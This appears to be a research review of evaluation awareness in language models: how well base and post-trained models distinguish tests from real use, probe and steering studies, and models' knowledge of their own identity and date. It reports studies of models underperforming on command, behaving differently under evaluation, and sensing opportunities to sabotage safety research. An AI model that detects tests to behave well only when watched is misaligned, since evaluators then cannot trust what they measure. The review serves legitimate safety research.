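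The crossed prompts are harder to classify than they need to be, though. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue no longer contains the question that made it a test, so a person who saw it alone would have little reason to call it one. A person would also reasonably guess that a four-option question came from a test, even if another model had made it out of a real request. Devbunova describes these two groups as proxies. A whole conversation also contains more evidence than one message, so the fall from 0.676 to 0.508 may reflect the loss of other useful cues as well as format. Format recognition probably accounts for most of instruction tuning's gain on the transcripts, and could account for all of it, but a study would have to run matched pairs on realistic conversations with the format balanced to show how much.

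Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Nayan and colleagues paraphrased the 400 test-or-deployment questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset without changing their meaning or adding hints about testing. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models, and the average change was a drop of 5 percentage points. If the models could work out where a prompt came from, neutral paraphrasing should have affected their accuracy less.

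Small models' own explanations also suggest that they rely on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six post-trained models to classify prompts and give their reasons, which another model then sorted into types. Below 5 billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned the prompt's layout or details that looked made up, such as mock websites. At around 12 billion, the share was about 60 per cent, and most of the other reasons were guesses about the prompt's purpose or recollections of a particular benchmark. These explanations may not match the computation that produced the answer, and the study included no base models. The results suggest that larger models can draw on more than layout, although remembering a benchmark from the training data is little evidence that a model understands its situation.

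### Explicit statements about testing

Post-training changes how models respond when they are told they are being tested. In one version of the Situational Awareness Dataset questions, Nayan and colleagues started every prompt with a sentence stating that the assistant is an AI undergoing testing. The sentence also appeared on the half of the prompts that came from real users, so it couldn't help models tell tests from real use. For the three Gemma models with results for both base and post-trained versions, the table gives the percentage-point change in the share of prompts they classified as tests.

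| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −4.7 | +42.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −8.0 | +42.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.0 | +49.3 |

The base models' answers barely changed, while the post-trained models' answers shifted to match the announcement. The accuracy of the post-trained Gemma 2 9B fell by 15 points because it now labeled many real prompts as tests. These answers are scored as wrong, but a reader who believed the prompt would make the same mistake. These three pairs are better evidence of post-training's effect on self-location than the transcript scores are, because the effect is large and has an obvious cause. Instruction tuning trains a model to base its answers on the information in the prompt, which here included the announcement that a test was under way.

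A similar announcement in the system prompt produced the same pattern, but weaker. Across the 11 matched pairs with results, the post-trained models lost an average of 0.027 AUROC and the base models lost 0.003, so the announcement removed part of the post-trained models' advantage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 0.092, compared with 0.029 for its base version.

### Frontier models

Newer commercial models do better than any of the 37 open ones, though the two groups were tested on different transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* tested 12 models, released between April 2025 and March 2026, on 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest. The four large open models in the study scored between 0.78 and 0.81. All 12 models are post-trained, and successive releases also differ in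 pretraining, so these results don't separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining.

The choice of real conversations can distort these scores. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge real users' coding sessions with six models. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a session explained 11 per cent of the variation in the judges' scores. If most of the real conversations in a collection come from one company's assistant, a model could score well by recognising that assistant's style.

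Frontier models also struggle when researchers match the tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real coding sessions at the UK AI Security Institute, had a model summarise what each user wanted, and reran the tasks with a simulated user and simulated tools. Models were then shown a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the simulated one. Most scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62 per cent. This is roughly comparable to the best open model's score on Devbunova's prompts, because AUROC is also based on comparing pairs with one example from each class.

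This control is more convincing because the prompts are realistic and the labels do not depend on turning a user's request into an exam question. The results also show that the models were relying on the task itself as a clue. All the models that Souly and colleagues tested could more easily tell simulated sessions from ordinary real ones when the simulation gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Few real users ask for help with such tasks, so a model can sensibly infer that a request like this is probably a test, and a better simulation would not prevent that inference.

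*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a more recent result from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. These percentages don't measure how well the models tell tests from real use, because all of the transcripts are tests. There is therefore no false-alarm rate from which to calculate an AUROC.

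### Why one score is not enough

Nayan and colleagues computed six measures for most of their models and correlated every pair. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. AUROC on the transcripts had a rank correlation of −0.18 with AUROC on the crossed prompts and −0.11 with the strength of the signal that probes detected inside the models.

With about 32 models, a correlation of −0.18 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.2. The true correlation could be weakly positive, but it is very unlikely to be as strong as it should be between two good measures of the same ability. Transcript scores are therefore no guide to which models can recognise a test in an unfamiliar format. The finding that instruction tuning improves test detection is also based on the transcript task and would need checking on every other measure.

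Nayan and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 35 models in several framings and measured how often the models complied. Models with higher transcript scores changed their behaviour less from one framing to another, and this correlation, −0.79, was the only significant one. It is −0.77 after controlling for size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone, so neither size nor the difference between base and post-trained models explains it. The quality of post-training might explain it, because more thorough post-training could plausibly produce both better answers to questions about transcripts and steadier refusals, without either causing the other.

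Average compliance was 18.0 per cent with the original wording, 13.2 per cent when a statement that a grader would assess the response was added to the prompt, and 12.2 per cent when the added statement was that the situation was real. Both statements lowered compliance, although they should have had opposite effects if models behaved well only when they detected a test. Any remark about the stakes may make refusal more likely.

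Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found something similar in agents at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance on safety tests. Correctly describing what the evaluation was for substantially improved its performance, and an incorrect description substantially reduced it. The transcript task only requires models to tell tests from real use, which may affect their behaviour less than knowing what a particular test measures.

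Direct questions also don't show whether a model would mention being tested unprompted. Heidari and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 checkpoints 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, sampled three answers to each, and had another model grade the answers for signs of test awareness. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with any such sign rose from 0.5 per cent in the base checkpoint to 3.7 per cent after instruction tuning, and was 2.5 per cent after DPO. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent after instruction tuning and 3.8 per cent after DPO.

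The whole increase consisted of answers the grader considered weak or ambiguous. Clear statements became rarer in both models. In the larger one, they fell from about 16 of the 3,000 answers in the base checkpoint to 2 after instruction tuning. The base model's clearer statements may have come from documents that contain benchmark questions and also discuss the benchmark.

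## Do base models already represent the difference between tests and real use?

A base model may process test prompts and real ones differently even if it can't correctly answer whether a prompt comes from a test. Researchers use probes to look for this difference in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Probes suit base models because they don't require the model to answer anything. They usually separate tests from real use about as well in base models as in the post-trained versions. The main exception is Olmo 3, in which instruction tuning made the separation clearer.

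### How a probe works

The simplest probes come from pairs of texts that differ in one respect, for example whether the reader is an evaluator or a user. Subtracting the average activation on one side from the average on the other gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction. For n pairs and a given layer:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

score(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

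Here a(x) is the layer's activation for text x, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the test and real-use versions of pair i, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the test versions averaged (3, 1) and the real-use versions (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0), and a prompt with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages. Each layer has its own direction and its own AUROC. An AUROC below 0.5 means real-use prompts tend to score higher than test prompts, the reverse of what the direction should produce.

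Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied this method to the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B. In their example pair, both texts contain the question of whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, followed by yes in one text and no in the other. The direction comes from the activations at the answer. To score a new prompt, they averaged over all its tokens. On the 400 test-or-deployment questions of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The probe therefore detected more than length or punctuation, though these simple features also did better than chance.

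### What a probe can't show

A probe trained to recognise tests may detect anything that tends to accompany them. Devbunova trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. It labelled as tests 94.5 per cent of user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, but none of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was relying on layout.

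When Devbunova included all four kinds of prompt in the training data, false alarms on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2 per cent and the classifier detected every conversational test. This is weaker evidence of a general concept of testing than it appears, because the classifier could have learned the four sources separately. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can usually split four distinct groups into two pairs, whichever pairs the experimenter chooses.

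Scores also depend on the kind of probe. Nayan and colleagues trained a classifier for the post-trained Gemma 2 9B on labelled SAD questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out questions. The difference-of-means probe for the same model reached 0.707 at its best layer. A low score from one probe is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Adding the probe direction to the activations recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. The model could act on the idea of deployment, but adding this direction was not an effective way to make it do so.

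### Eleven matched pairs

Nayan and colleagues computed difference-of-means probes for 36 model variants, including 11 matched pairs. The table shows the AUROC on SAD questions at each model's best layer.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.675 | 0.687 | +0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.755 | 0.707 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.761 | 0.680 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.772 | 0.755 | −0.02 |
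| Gemma 3 12B | 0.696 | 0.810 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.595 | 0.718 | +0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.770 | 0.860 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.757 | 0.696 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.753 | 0.707 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.686 | 0.659 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.752 | 0.675 | −0.08 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.723 | 0.00 |

The paper does not report these means, which are calculated here from its per-model figures. Post-training raised the score in only 4 of the 11 pairs. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change runs from about −0.05 to 0.05. The average effect could therefore be small in either direction, but it is unlikely to be a gain as large as the 0.15 or 0.17 by which instruction tuning improved some models' answers about transcripts.

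Both means are too high because Nayan and colleagues chose the best layer using the same questions they report results on. With 400 questions, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of 30 independent probes of this kind would score about 0.56 on average. A base model and its post-trained version have the same number of layers, so the inflation should be similar for both and largely cancel when they are compared. However, it makes the base Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.595, hard to distinguish from a model with no signal.

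Averaging over all layers avoids this selection and gives 0.553 for the base models and 0.518 for the post-trained ones. The average is no better a measure of how much information is present, because layers that separate the prompts in the wrong direction cancel out layers that separate them correctly. But it also shows no gain from post-training.

Instruction tuning improved the answers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the most, but it changed their probe scores in opposite directions. In Gemma, the AUROC of the model's answers rose by 0.17 while the probe score fell by 0.05, which suggests that tuning taught the model to express a distinction it already represented. In Llama, the AUROC of the answers rose by 0.15 and the probe score by 0.12, so tuning may have strengthened the representation itself.

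Five Gemma pairs also have probe scores on Devbunova's prompts, which vary benchmark format and origin independently. The mean scores are again almost equal, 0.701 for the base models and 0.699 for the post-trained ones. In four of the ten models, the best layer moved by at least 20 layers between the two data sets. In the base Gemma 3 12B, it moved from layer 46 to layer 2. A single representation of "this is a test" should appear at similar depths in both data sets, so the probes were probably detecting different features in each.

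### The exception of Olmo 3

In Olmo 3, by contrast, the separation improved with instruction tuning. Heidari and colleagues built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task but differed in a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user:" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Using the activation at the last token, they tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real users' prompts. The probes already did so in the base checkpoints at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The AUROC rose after instruction tuning, then stayed roughly stable through DPO and the training of the reasoning version.

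The direction itself also changed mainly at instruction tuning. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two directions, is 1 when they coincide and close to 0 for two random directions in a space this large. Among the three post-trained checkpoints it was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. Between the base checkpoint and the post-trained ones it was 0.72 in the smaller model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the larger (about 34 degrees). Instruction tuning thus seems to have adjusted a direction that pretraining had produced, and later stages barely moved it.

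Chance may explain some of the disagreement with the 11 pairs. Two of those pairs drawn at random would both show a rise about one time in nine. The two Olmo models also share a developer and much of their training recipe, so they may be more likely than a random two to show the same result.

Another possible explanation is where the researchers read the activations. Heidari and colleagues format each prompt with the model's chat template and read its last token, the point from which an assistant starts to answer. Instruction tuning trains a model to gather the information it needs for its answer at that point, while nothing in a base model's training particularly encourages this. Nayan and colleagues average over every token, so moving the same information to the end of the prompt would change their scores little. The choice had a large effect on the results for Nemotron 49B, another model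 Heidari and colleagues tested. Reading the last token in its middle and late layers gave an AUROC near chance, while averaging over tokens gave about 0.3, a clear separation in the wrong direction.

An experiment unrelated to testing fits this explanation. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Olmo 2 7B for information that the model had to recall from its prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at instruction tuning and then levelled off, while recall failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. According to the paper, this does not establish which stage formed the representation. The similar jump suggests that instruction tuning may make prompt information in general easier to read out.

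The test prompts also differ between the studies. Many MASK prompts assign the model a role and pressure it to say something false, which ordinary users seldom do. Instruction tuning teaches models to follow assigned roles, so it could make MASK prompts easier to distinguish from user prompts without affecting any representation of being tested. The pairs used to build the probe match in style and topic, which reduces this risk but can't remove it from the prompts used to test the probe.

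### What the models write

Olmo 3's written answers changed at the same stage, instruction tuning. The share of answers to MASK prompts with a nonzero awareness score rose by 3.2 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points in the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's share was only 0.4 points above the smaller model's before instruction tuning and slightly below it afterwards. Instruction tuning therefore raised this share far more than a fourfold increase in model size did. When Heidari and colleagues repeated the test with one answer per prompt and no random sampling, the share rose from 0.3 to 4.2 per cent in the smaller model and from 0.9 to 3.8 per cent in the larger.

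Such figures depend heavily on the grading instructions. With a looser scale from 0 to 100, the same grading model gave nonzero scores to 67 and 64 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' answers. Heidari and colleagues read 80 answers from the later reasoning checkpoints and two Qwen models that scored high on the loose scale and zero on the strict one. Only four mentioned evaluation explicitly, and most of the others discussed the instructions or the assigned role. The strict scale is more believable, though nobody checked it against human graders.

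The training data may explain why models mention tests more often during instruction tuning. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, counted how often the models raised the possibility of a test while reasoning about 444 safety prompts. The rate was about 1.2 per cent at the last pretraining checkpoint and much higher during instruction tuning. It fell sharply at DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. They also examined 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the instruction-tuning and the DPO data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the instruction-tuning answers, and 21 per cent of them mentioned the possibility of a test. In the DPO data, 8 per cent of the preferred answers and 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones did.

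Olmo 3 therefore learned to mention testing at least partly by imitating another model that did so. DPO then made it mention testing less, even though the preferred answers did so more often than the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest this happened because only 8 per cent of the preferred answers mentioned testing, well below the rate the model had reached. DPO had no comparable effect on the MASK prompts, so its influence may depend on the kind of prompt.

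### Do probe scores predict those remarks?

Instruction tuning raised both the probe score and the awareness score in Olmo 3, but Heidari and colleagues found little sign that prompts with more test-like activations are more likely to lead a model to mention testing. Across their six main models and all layers, the rank correlation between the two scores stayed between −0.19 and 0.19. In four of the six models, random directions did at least as well as the probe.

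The correlation has a low ceiling, however, because so few answers mention testing. If p is the share of nonzero scores and one treats those scores as equal, the rank correlation ρ is related to the AUROC for picking out the prompts that produce them:

ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) · (2·AUROC − 1)

In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, only about 3.2 per cent of answers have a nonzero score (p ≈ 0.032), so even a perfect probe would have a correlation of only 0.31. The highest observed correlation, 0.159, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, which looks much stronger. But the best random direction reached 0.124, or an AUROC of about 0.70, so most of that apparent success comes from picking the best result out of many. In the base checkpoint, only 0.5 per cent of answers have a nonzero score and a perfect probe would reach only 0.12, so the observed correlation (at most 0.05) is almost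 uninformative.

Heidari and colleagues tested the connection more directly by adding the probe direction to the activations while the model was writing and measuring the change in the awareness score. Steering towards the test side raised the average score at one or more layers in every Olmo checkpoint, including both base models. The effect grew with each stage of training in the smaller model, but was strongest in the base checkpoint of the larger one. These results suggest the direction can already influence a base model's text, but the steering experiments lacked the random-direction controls used in the AUROC tests.

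Nayan and colleagues did include that control, in a post-trained model. Adding a direction to three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered its AUROC on chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, whereas a random direction changed it by 0.009. Steering a single layer had almost no effect in three other models. The direction can affect a post-trained model's answers when the steering is strong enough, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it without steering.

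### Does size strengthen the representation?

Researchers expected size to matter before anyone had built these probes. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied out-of-context reasoning, which means applying a fact from training when the prompt doesn't mention it. A model would need this ability to exploit what it had read about safety tests. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked each model to reply as one of the chatbots, without repeating the description in the prompt.

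Models trained on copies of a single description reached at most 6 per cent accuracy, compared with 2 per cent for an untrained model. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 reached 17 per cent. Accuracy rose with size among both GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 base models. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them. Larger models also did the tasks better when the description was in the prompt, so some of their advantage came from being better at the tasks themselves.

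All these models had the same fine-tuning, so post-training can't explain the trend. But the experiment measured whether models apply facts to a situation, and a larger model could do that better without being any better at telling test prompts from real ones. Berglund and colleagues left open whether pretraining or fine-tuning would contribute more to situational awareness in future models.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied the probes of Nguyen and colleagues to its series of instruction-tuned models. It reports that the separation at the best layer follows a power law:

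|AUROC − 0.5| = k·Nᵅ

N is the parameter count, and k and α are constants. This is a straight line with slope α when both axes are logarithmic. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but doesn't give a value for α or a measure of how well the law fits. It also counts 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family, which it excludes.

The law can't hold for long, because the measure it predicts can't exceed 0.5. The 70-billion-parameter model of Nguyen and colleagues already scored 0.316, so a score 1.6 times as high would reach that limit. The measure also depends on formatting. GPT-OSS 20B separated the prompts much better with its standard chat template than with two alternatives, although the weights were the same.

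Leaving out Qwen is a bigger problem. The paper cites earlier reports that Qwen models had trained on benchmark data, but it also acknowledges that their scores did not rise with size as expected, so excluding them makes the proposed law look better. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. To check for memorisation, Manek gave the models the beginnings of 50 SAD questions and compared their completions with the real endings. The overlap was low in every family, and no higher in Qwen than in the others. This makes simple memorisation of the questions unlikely, though a model could still have read a great deal about AI testing.

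The next table lists AUROC scores in order of model size for Manek's two main families and for the Gemma 3 models that Nayan and colleagues tested. The exponents come from least-squares fits of the power law to these published scores.

| Models | Billions of parameters | Best-layer AUROC | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Manek) | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | −0.01 |
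| Gemma 2 (Manek) | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | −0.41 |
| Gemma 3, post-trained (Nayan and colleagues) | 1, 4, 12 | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3, base (Nayan and colleagues) | 1, 4, 12 | 0.761, 0.772, 0.696 | −0.11 |

If the power law were universal, α would be positive and roughly the same in every model family. But Qwen 2.5 shows no trend, and Gemma 2 gets worse with size. The post-trained Gemma 3 models do improve with size as the law predicts, and five of the ten models named in the paper that proposed the law are from that family. The base Gemma 3 models don't improve, so a trend among post-trained models may again be weak evidence about pretraining.

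The decline in Gemma 2 is also uncertain. Between 2 and 9 billion parameters, Manek's scores fall from 0.756 to 0.660, while those of Nayan and colleagues rise from 0.675 to 0.755 in the base models and from 0.687 to 0.707 in the post-trained ones. Manek doesn't state whether the checkpoints were base or post-trained, but the two studies disagree in either case. Two teams using nearly the same method on the same model family can evidently get scores that differ by more than 0.05, which is as large as many of the disputed effects of model size.

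In linear fits across the 11 matched pairs, the base models' scores fall by 0.04 for each tenfold increase in size, and the post-trained models' scores rise by 0.01. Each slope has a standard error of about 0.04, so neither differs clearly from zero. The pairs only go up to 12 billion parameters, and the trend could be different in much larger models.

The layers where the probes work best also cast doubt on what they measure. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer was close to the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but at the very beginning at 14 and 32 billion. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the context of a prompt more abstractly and earlier in processing. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it seems more likely that the probe is picking up which words the prompt contains. That model's best layer is the first of 48, and Manek's probes read each layer's input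 before attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information. At that point a token's activation depends only on the token itself, so the average over a prompt is in effect a weighted word count. Larger models have no obvious advantage at counting words, which may partly explain why they don't reliably score higher.

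## Do models know their own name, maker and date?

A model learns its own name and maker mostly from post-training or the system prompt, because its pretraining data rarely link the model to either. Its estimate of the date comes partly from pretraining. The table groups facts about a model by their usual source.

| Fact | Usual source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What language models are and how developers train them | Pretraining text | Papers, books and websites describe language models in general |
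| The model's name, maker and release | Post-training or the system prompt | Developers often settle the name and release after collecting the corpus, and text about a company doesn't tell a model that the company made it |
| The training cutoff | Post-training, or inference from the pretraining data | The data stop at some point, but no document in them gives that point |
| Today's date | The prompt, or inference | The date changes while the weights stay the same |

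There are exceptions. A developer can put an assistant's name into midtraining data, and the corpus for a new model in an established family probably mentions the older ones.

### Why size can't replace missing data

Suppose a company picks its assistant's name X after collecting the pretraining data D. A model that has trained only on D, however large, can expect to name itself correctly with at most this probability:

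P(correct) ≤ maxₓ P(X = x | D)

The right-hand side is the probability that the best possible guess from the data is correct. If the data leave ten names equally likely, no model can guess correctly more than 10 per cent of the time on average. More parameters may bring a model closer to this limit, which only more information can raise.

Size can help when the training data contain clues. A model could in principle infer that its data end in late 2023, recall that companies tend to release assistants within a year of the data cutoff and keep them in use for a year or more, and guess that it is now 2025. This requires general knowledge and some reasoning, both of which tend to improve with size.

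### Base models and their post-trained versions

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a paired test of identity in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They tried to push models into making false statements about themselves, using an automated attack tool that starts from 50 prompts and keeps rewriting the successful ones. Their strict score is the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another known model or another company's product.

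| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs. Among the base models, the largest scored higher than the smallest, by 0.003 in Qwen and 0.128 in Llama. One would expect this if the right name is missing from the corpus.

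The score counts false claims, so a model that called itself "an AI assistant" and gave no name would get a perfect score. Qwen's near-zero scores also seem to depend on the language of the question. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Qwen 2.5 models often gave a wrong name in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. No larger study appears to have put ordinary identity questions to both base models and their post-trained versions. The five pairs therefore support a conclusion about the direction of the effect, but provide little evidence of its typical size.

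A model can learn its name from very little post-training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's pretraining data ends in December 2023 and Tülu 3 dates from 2024, so that data can't have mentioned it. Tülu 3 learned its name and maker from a few hundred prompts in a set of about 940,000. It also overgeneralized, and sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models.

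### How often do post-trained models give the wrong name?

Early work counted how many models made at least one mistake. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models with up to 77 questions each, stopping at a model's first confused answer. Seven models (26 per cent) gave one, most often about who had created them. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had earlier appeared to credit OpenAI with its development, but in this test it gave its own name and maker every time.

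The share of models that give a wrong name at least once depends heavily on the number of questions. If a model gives a wrong name in a share r of its answers, the chance of at least one wrong name in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. *Who do LLMs self identify as* covers 190 models, with 320 answers from each (eight short questions in eight languages, sampled five times). A model that is wrong in only 0.3 per cent of its answers has a 62 per cent chance of giving at least one wrong name in 320. About 60 per cent of the models gave at least one, but the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers. The overall rate was about 8 per cent, so a minority of models made most of the mistakes.

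Indirect questions produce far more errors. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 post-trained models with 12 prompts (nine for models that can't read images), holding ten conversations per prompt. One prompt asks how a museum exhibit about the model would name its developer, and another asks which organisation a film detective would point to. If an answer was evasive, a second model generated up to three follow-up questions. The share of conversations containing a direct false claim ranged from 0 per cent for some models to 82 per cent for MiniMax M2.5.

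Some of these models also do badly on plain questions. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made direct false claims in 61 per cent of STEMMA conversations, and Step 3.5 Flash did so in 66 per cent. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier LessWrong survey of 102 models, used simple questions and greetings and reported rates of 39 and 27 per cent for the two models. These lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use, because the STEMMA prompts invite role play and Krishna and Jain found that their automatic judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

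The largest changes in STEMMA came between successive versions of the same model. The rate fell from 61 to 11 per cent between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74 to 14 per cent between Qwen 3.5-Plus and 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that better identity training caused the drops but couldn't confirm it. The versions may also differ in pretraining, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training.

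### What the system prompt supplies

Companies often begin a chat product's system prompt with the assistant's name. Researchers who use the same model through its programming interface (API) usually don't get that prompt, which can greatly affect their results. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of good and bad words and had them write one of two model names beside each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Claude" in 90 per cent of its choices. Through the API, it did so in 51 per cent, where chance would give 50. Adding one line to the system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT raised this to 91 per cent.

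A system prompt that falsely identified GPT-4o as Claude worked just as well, and the model almost always matched "Claude" with words such as "I" and "me". Post-training had evidently not tied GPT-4o firmly to its own name. Lehr and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash said they were Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were. That is weaker evidence, because the question assumes that they are Claude.

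An identity test therefore has to control the system prompt. Both LessWrong surveys left out hosting services where a very short message produced an unexpectedly high token count, which suggested that the service was adding hidden text.

### Where the wrong names come from

Text on the web can give a model the wrong name before post-training begins. Anthropic compares a pretrained model to an author who has to model the characters in a story. If the character is an AI assistant, a good guess at its name is the most common assistant name in the corpus, which was ChatGPT for some time after 2022. Instruction tuning that teaches the model an assistant's manner but not its name does not change this guess.

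Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can put the wrong name into its post-training data. If an example answer reads "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", instruction tuning makes the model more likely to produce those words, just as it would with the developer's own name. Deleting every such sentence might not prevent this, because the model could still infer the name from the remaining answers if they closely resemble Claude's.

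The wrong names that models give can hint at the cause. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name in *Who do LLMs self identify as*, it was Claude 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot AI and two other companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Distillation is a plausible explanation for Kimi's answers but a poor one for those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which called itself ChatGPT or DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Chinese web text about those assistants seems a likelier source. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers and claimed more than a dozen identities, which suggests that it had no settled name.

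Researchers have drawn firmer conclusions than this evidence supports. Li, Zhuang and colleagues compared how often the confused models and the models they claimed to be used different parts of speech. They found clear differences and attributed the confusion to hallucination rather than copying. Their comparison makes it unlikely that the confused models are relabelled copies, but a model can learn from some of another's outputs and still write differently. Lee and colleagues interpret the higher scores of base models as a sign of more distillation, but ordinary web text about ChatGPT could produce the same scores.

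### Which year do models assume?

Post-training affects which year's facts a model gives and which year it names as the present. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, studied the first effect with 20,148 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2 70B had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions with the correct answers for 2022, without mentioning any date, then tested it on other questions.

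The scores in the next table measure word overlap with the correct answers. The "any year" score also credits answers that used to be correct. The 2022 score divided by the "any year" score, a ratio calculated for this report, is a rough measure of how much of a model's usable knowledge is up to date.

| Llama 2 | 2022 score, before → after | Any-year score, before → after | Ratio, before → after |
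|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.4 → 17.6 | 41.1 → 43.1 | 25% → 41% |
| 13B | 13.0 → 20.5 | 45.5 → 46.5 | 29% → 44% |
| 70B | 17.2 → 27.9 | 55.9 → 55.4 | 31% → 50% |

A tenfold increase in size raised the 2022 score about as much as fine-tuning the smallest model did, but the larger model knew more about every year, while fine-tuning mainly changed which year's knowledge the model used. Ordinary instruction tuning did not have this effect. Tülu 2 70B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, scored 16.2 on the 2022 answers. Fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't help either, so the gain didn't come from learning the question format.

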